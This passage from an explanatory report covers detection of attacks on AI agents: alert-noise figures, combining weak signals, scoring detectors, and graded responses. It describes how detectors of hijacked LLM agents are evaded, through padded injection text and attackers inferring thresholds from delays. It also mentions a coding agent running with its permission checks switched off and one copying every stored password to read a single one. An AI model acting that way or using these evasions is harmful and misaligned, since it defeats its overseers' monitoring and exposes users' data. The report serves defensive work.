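Companies' own AI tools are adding to the load. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, analysed about 16.9 million alerts for the security company Intezer. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, came from AI tools and agents. Fishbein sorted these by what had caused them:

- **Noise (94.1 percent):** legitimate activity that set off a detection rule, usually one written before AI agents existed
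- **Risks (5.8 percent):** unsafe use without a break-in, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off
- **Real attacks (0.02 percent):** confirmed compromises or attackers' operations, or about 15 alerts

The figures mostly describe ordinary work, though people sometimes quote them as evidence about attacks on AI systems. None of the real attacks came through a company's own AI agent. The clearest examples of real attacks were fraudulent emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait.

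A single rule at one customer produced 55 percent of the alerts rated "critical". The rule flagged a Windows program that a developer's coding agent was using to set up its workspace. Software closed 81.7 percent of the AI-related alerts and passed 5.4 percent to an analyst.

Fishbein reports that these alerts rose by 685 percent from February to June 2026, to almost eight times their February level. The article uses the 685 percent figure for the number of alerts in one place and for their share of all alerts in another, and it also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months. It says the data came from "numerous enterprise environments" but not how many, so a few fast-growing customers could account for much of the rise. Intezer sells software that sorts alerts automatically, and its own staff decided what counted as noise.

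Fishbein sensibly advises companies to adjust the noisiest rules. But a company that silences every alert about shells started by coding agents would also silence the alert when an attacker hijacks one of those agents. It would be safer to exclude specific harmless actions, such as the workspace set-up, and keep the alert for an agent that copies out all the passwords stored on a machine. Fishbein found an agent that did this to read one password.

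### Joining weak signs

A second signal can make an uncertain alarm much more useful. The calculation is easier with odds, the number of attacks for each harmless request:

odds after the signal = odds before × *P*(signal | attack) / *P*(signal | harmless).

In the provider's case, the odds that a request is an attack start at about 1 to 100,000. An alarm from the detector multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, to about 1 to 101. Suppose a separate check on tool calls flags 80 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless requests. If it also flags the request, the odds rise by a factor of 80 to about 1 to 1.26, a 44 percent chance of an attack. If the provider required both flags, it would have about 18 alarms a day instead of 1,010, but it would miss about two of the ten attacks.

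This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, so a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Signals from one event are rarely independent. If a customer pastes in text full of odd symbols, a check for invisible characters and a check for unusual tokens may both flag them. Suppose the second check flags half of the harmless requests that the first flagged. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which raises the chance from 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

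Using two different models for the same check may not be enough, because they can make the same mistakes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, gave the same monitoring instructions to a Llama model and a Claude model. The two models' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Both models are often right, so they would agree to some extent even if their errors were unrelated, but the published detection rates imply a kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5 in that case.

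Signals from different components are more likely to be independent. Suppose 10,000 addresses contact the appliance company's gateway each day and one belongs to an attacker. The company watches for three weak signs: a scan, a request for a model it doesn't use, and a failed administrator login. Each sign appears for 60 percent of attackers and 2 percent of other visitors, independently of the other two signs.

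| When to raise an alarm | Attackers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After any one sign | 93.6% | 588 a day |
| After any two signs | 64.8% | 12 a day |
| After all three signs | 21.6% | About one every 12 days |

Alerting on any single sign would overwhelm the team, but waiting for all three would miss most attackers. Requiring two signs is a reasonable compromise here, though it gives the attacker more time before the alarm. Microsoft's rule for a gateway that starts a shell also combines several conditions. All three signs can still have the same innocent cause, such as a security test the company ordered.

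Checking fewer requests can also improve precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of events. For example, 2,000 of the provider's million requests might lead to a payment, and those might include eight of the ten attacks. If it checked only those requests, the original detector would raise about eight true alarms and two false ones, but the other two attacks would go unchecked.

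### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the share of all requests that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when attacks are rare. The provider's detector makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million requests, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. A program that never raises an alarm misses all ten attacks but makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.999 percent.

Researchers often use AUROC instead, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise.

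Abbasi and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They used AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions, to test detectors that look for hijacked agents in the records of finished sessions. The table gives the results they calculated for a case where attackers had hijacked 2 percent of sessions.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Attacks caught | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Alarms that are true |
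|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Order of tool calls and general behaviour | 0.936 | 68.2% | 58 | 23.8% |
| A language model's judgement of each action | 0.856 | 84.7% | 233 | 7.3% |

The harmless sessions in a test matter as much as the attacks. For the detector in the top row, 11.7 percent of alarms were true when the test used only ordinary harmless sessions, and 3.9 percent when it used only harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. A developer could therefore triple the measured precision by choosing easier harmless sessions.

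Another detector, which used the words in each record, reached an AUROC of 0.999. But it had learned how AgentDrift's sessions were generated. For example, "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the harmless training records and 5 percent of the attacked ones. On recorded sessions from AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520, hardly better than guessing. The language model in the bottom row, which was not trained on either collection, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo. Even so, if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in ten of its alarms there would be true.

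Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven evaluations of similar detectors. In tests that also included harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the total, far more than a security team would normally expect. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested a detector against attackers who adapt to it.

Adapting to a detector can be easy. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the text that the attacker controls, the share of attacks caught by the detector in the top row fell from 77.1 percent to 3.3 percent, and the detector in the middle row caught none. Both had learned that long tool results usually belong to harmless sessions. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled the agent.

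A good score for early detection should also show when the alarm came. Suppose the appliance company tries two detectors on the same 20 attacks on its support assistant:

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught at any time | 18 | 13 |
| Caught before the model used a tool | 4 | 12 |
| Caught within a minute of the first malicious message | 5 | 12 |
| Caught when the testers knew how the detector worked | 3 | 9 |
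| Alarms per analyst per day | 60 | 15 |

Detector B is the better choice for early detection. Detector A catches more attacks, but usually after the refund has gone out, and it raises more alarms than an analyst can check. The number of attacks caught within a minute is more informative than the average time to detection. That average usually leaves out missed attacks, so a detector could improve it by missing every slow attack.

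### What the tests are based on

Developers have few real attacks to test a detector on. Sidhu and colleagues found that databases and laws define AI incidents differently, which makes incident records hard to combine. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, such as attacks that a company stops early. Other high-risk industries routinely record near misses.

Honeypots capture real attacks but no normal customer traffic, so a developer can use them to check whether a detector recognises an attack, but not to estimate how many false alarms a company would get.

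Many published results come from vendors that test their own products. A vendor can choose the attacks, the harmless examples and the threshold, and has little reason to publish a bad result. Its figures may still be correct, but a buyer can't compare them with another vendor's unless both ran the same test.

Even an honest test may include too few harmless requests to show that false alarms are rare. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless requests, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. The word-based detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions in its test, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, or 4,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

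A company can do part of the testing itself. It could run a new detector silently on its own traffic for two weeks to see how many alarms to expect, and plant some harmless test attacks to see which ones the detector catches and when. However, the planted attacks can represent only the methods the testers know.

### The Oxford programme and the 2026 agenda

Oxford Martin School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024) announced a programme on AI threat detection, directed by Sadie Creese, that set out to fill these gaps. The researchers planned a tool that would continuously monitor an AI system's data, models and surroundings for signs of compromise, and a database of attacks and responses for testing how well detection works. They also wanted to learn how accuracy varies with the type of model and how organisations use it.

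University of Oxford's *Research Associate on AI Threat Detection* (2024) advertised a research post on the programme until 31 August 2026. As of December 2026, the programme doesn't appear to have published the tool, the database or any test results. A staff profile, University of Oxford's *Louise Axon-Jones*, still describes the tool as an aim. Its list of selected publications ends in 2022 with an earlier study of security analysts' views on alarms, "99% false positives".

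Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out a broader agenda, with priorities chosen by more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. None of its 18 priority areas is about detection alone. The experts ranked the sharing of information about incidents second in importance, and plans for responding to incidents third in cost-effectiveness. Most of what the agenda asks for on detection comes under these two headings:

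- tools that detect tampering with a model, investigate compromised training data and contain an attack automatically
- collections of real incidents for research and for testing tools
- standard reports of incidents and near misses
- exercises that simulate attacks such as model theft, to test whether a team notices them and can coordinate a response

These requests address the shortage of real cases. The paper discloses that some contributors have a commercial interest in the agenda. Gekker works for Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, and another contributor co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. Reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations checked the paper for bias.

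### Acting on an uncertain alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that arises when attacks are rare. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Defenders can instead use graded responses, which become stronger as the evidence grows.

Suppose a response costs *C* if the alarm is false and prevents a loss of *H* if it is true. If *p* is the probability of an attack, the response is worthwhile when

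*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The table applies this to the support assistant, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost if false | Loss prevented if true | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the session down | £0.10 | £20 | 0.5% |
| Have an employee approve the refund | £4 | £240 | 1.6% |
| End the session | £60 | £240 | 20% |
| Remove the refund tool from every session | £3,000 | £5,000 | 37.5% |

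An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being true doesn't justify an employee's time, but it does justify slowing the session. If a second, independent signal raises the chance to 44 percent, even removing the tool for everyone is worthwhile. Software can take mild steps like slowing a session immediately, so 1,000 false alarms, which no team could investigate, might cost only £100 in total.

The response also has to fit the attack. A 30-second delay after each suspicious message would have stretched the 482 attempts on Freysa over about four hours, long enough for someone to notice. A delay wouldn't prevent an undeserved refund that takes a single message, but holding the payment for approval would. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly says that more false alarms may be justified when a suspicious phone call triggers a callback before a large transfer than when the alarm blocks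 a routine call.

Gekker and colleagues list stronger steps for companies that run models, including restricting what an agent can do, revoking access, isolating the servers that run a model and going back to an earlier version known to be safe. They want organisations to decide in advance who may order such disruptive steps. Otherwise, the team could lose the time gained from an early alarm while looking for someone with the authority to act.

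Attackers can exploit graded responses too. They may infer from a sudden delay which message looked suspicious, then reword the next one. Someone trying to disrupt the business could also set off alarms deliberately until the company removes the refund tool for every customer. The company can limit this disruption by applying mild steps only to the suspicious session and requiring evidence from several components before it restricts everyone.
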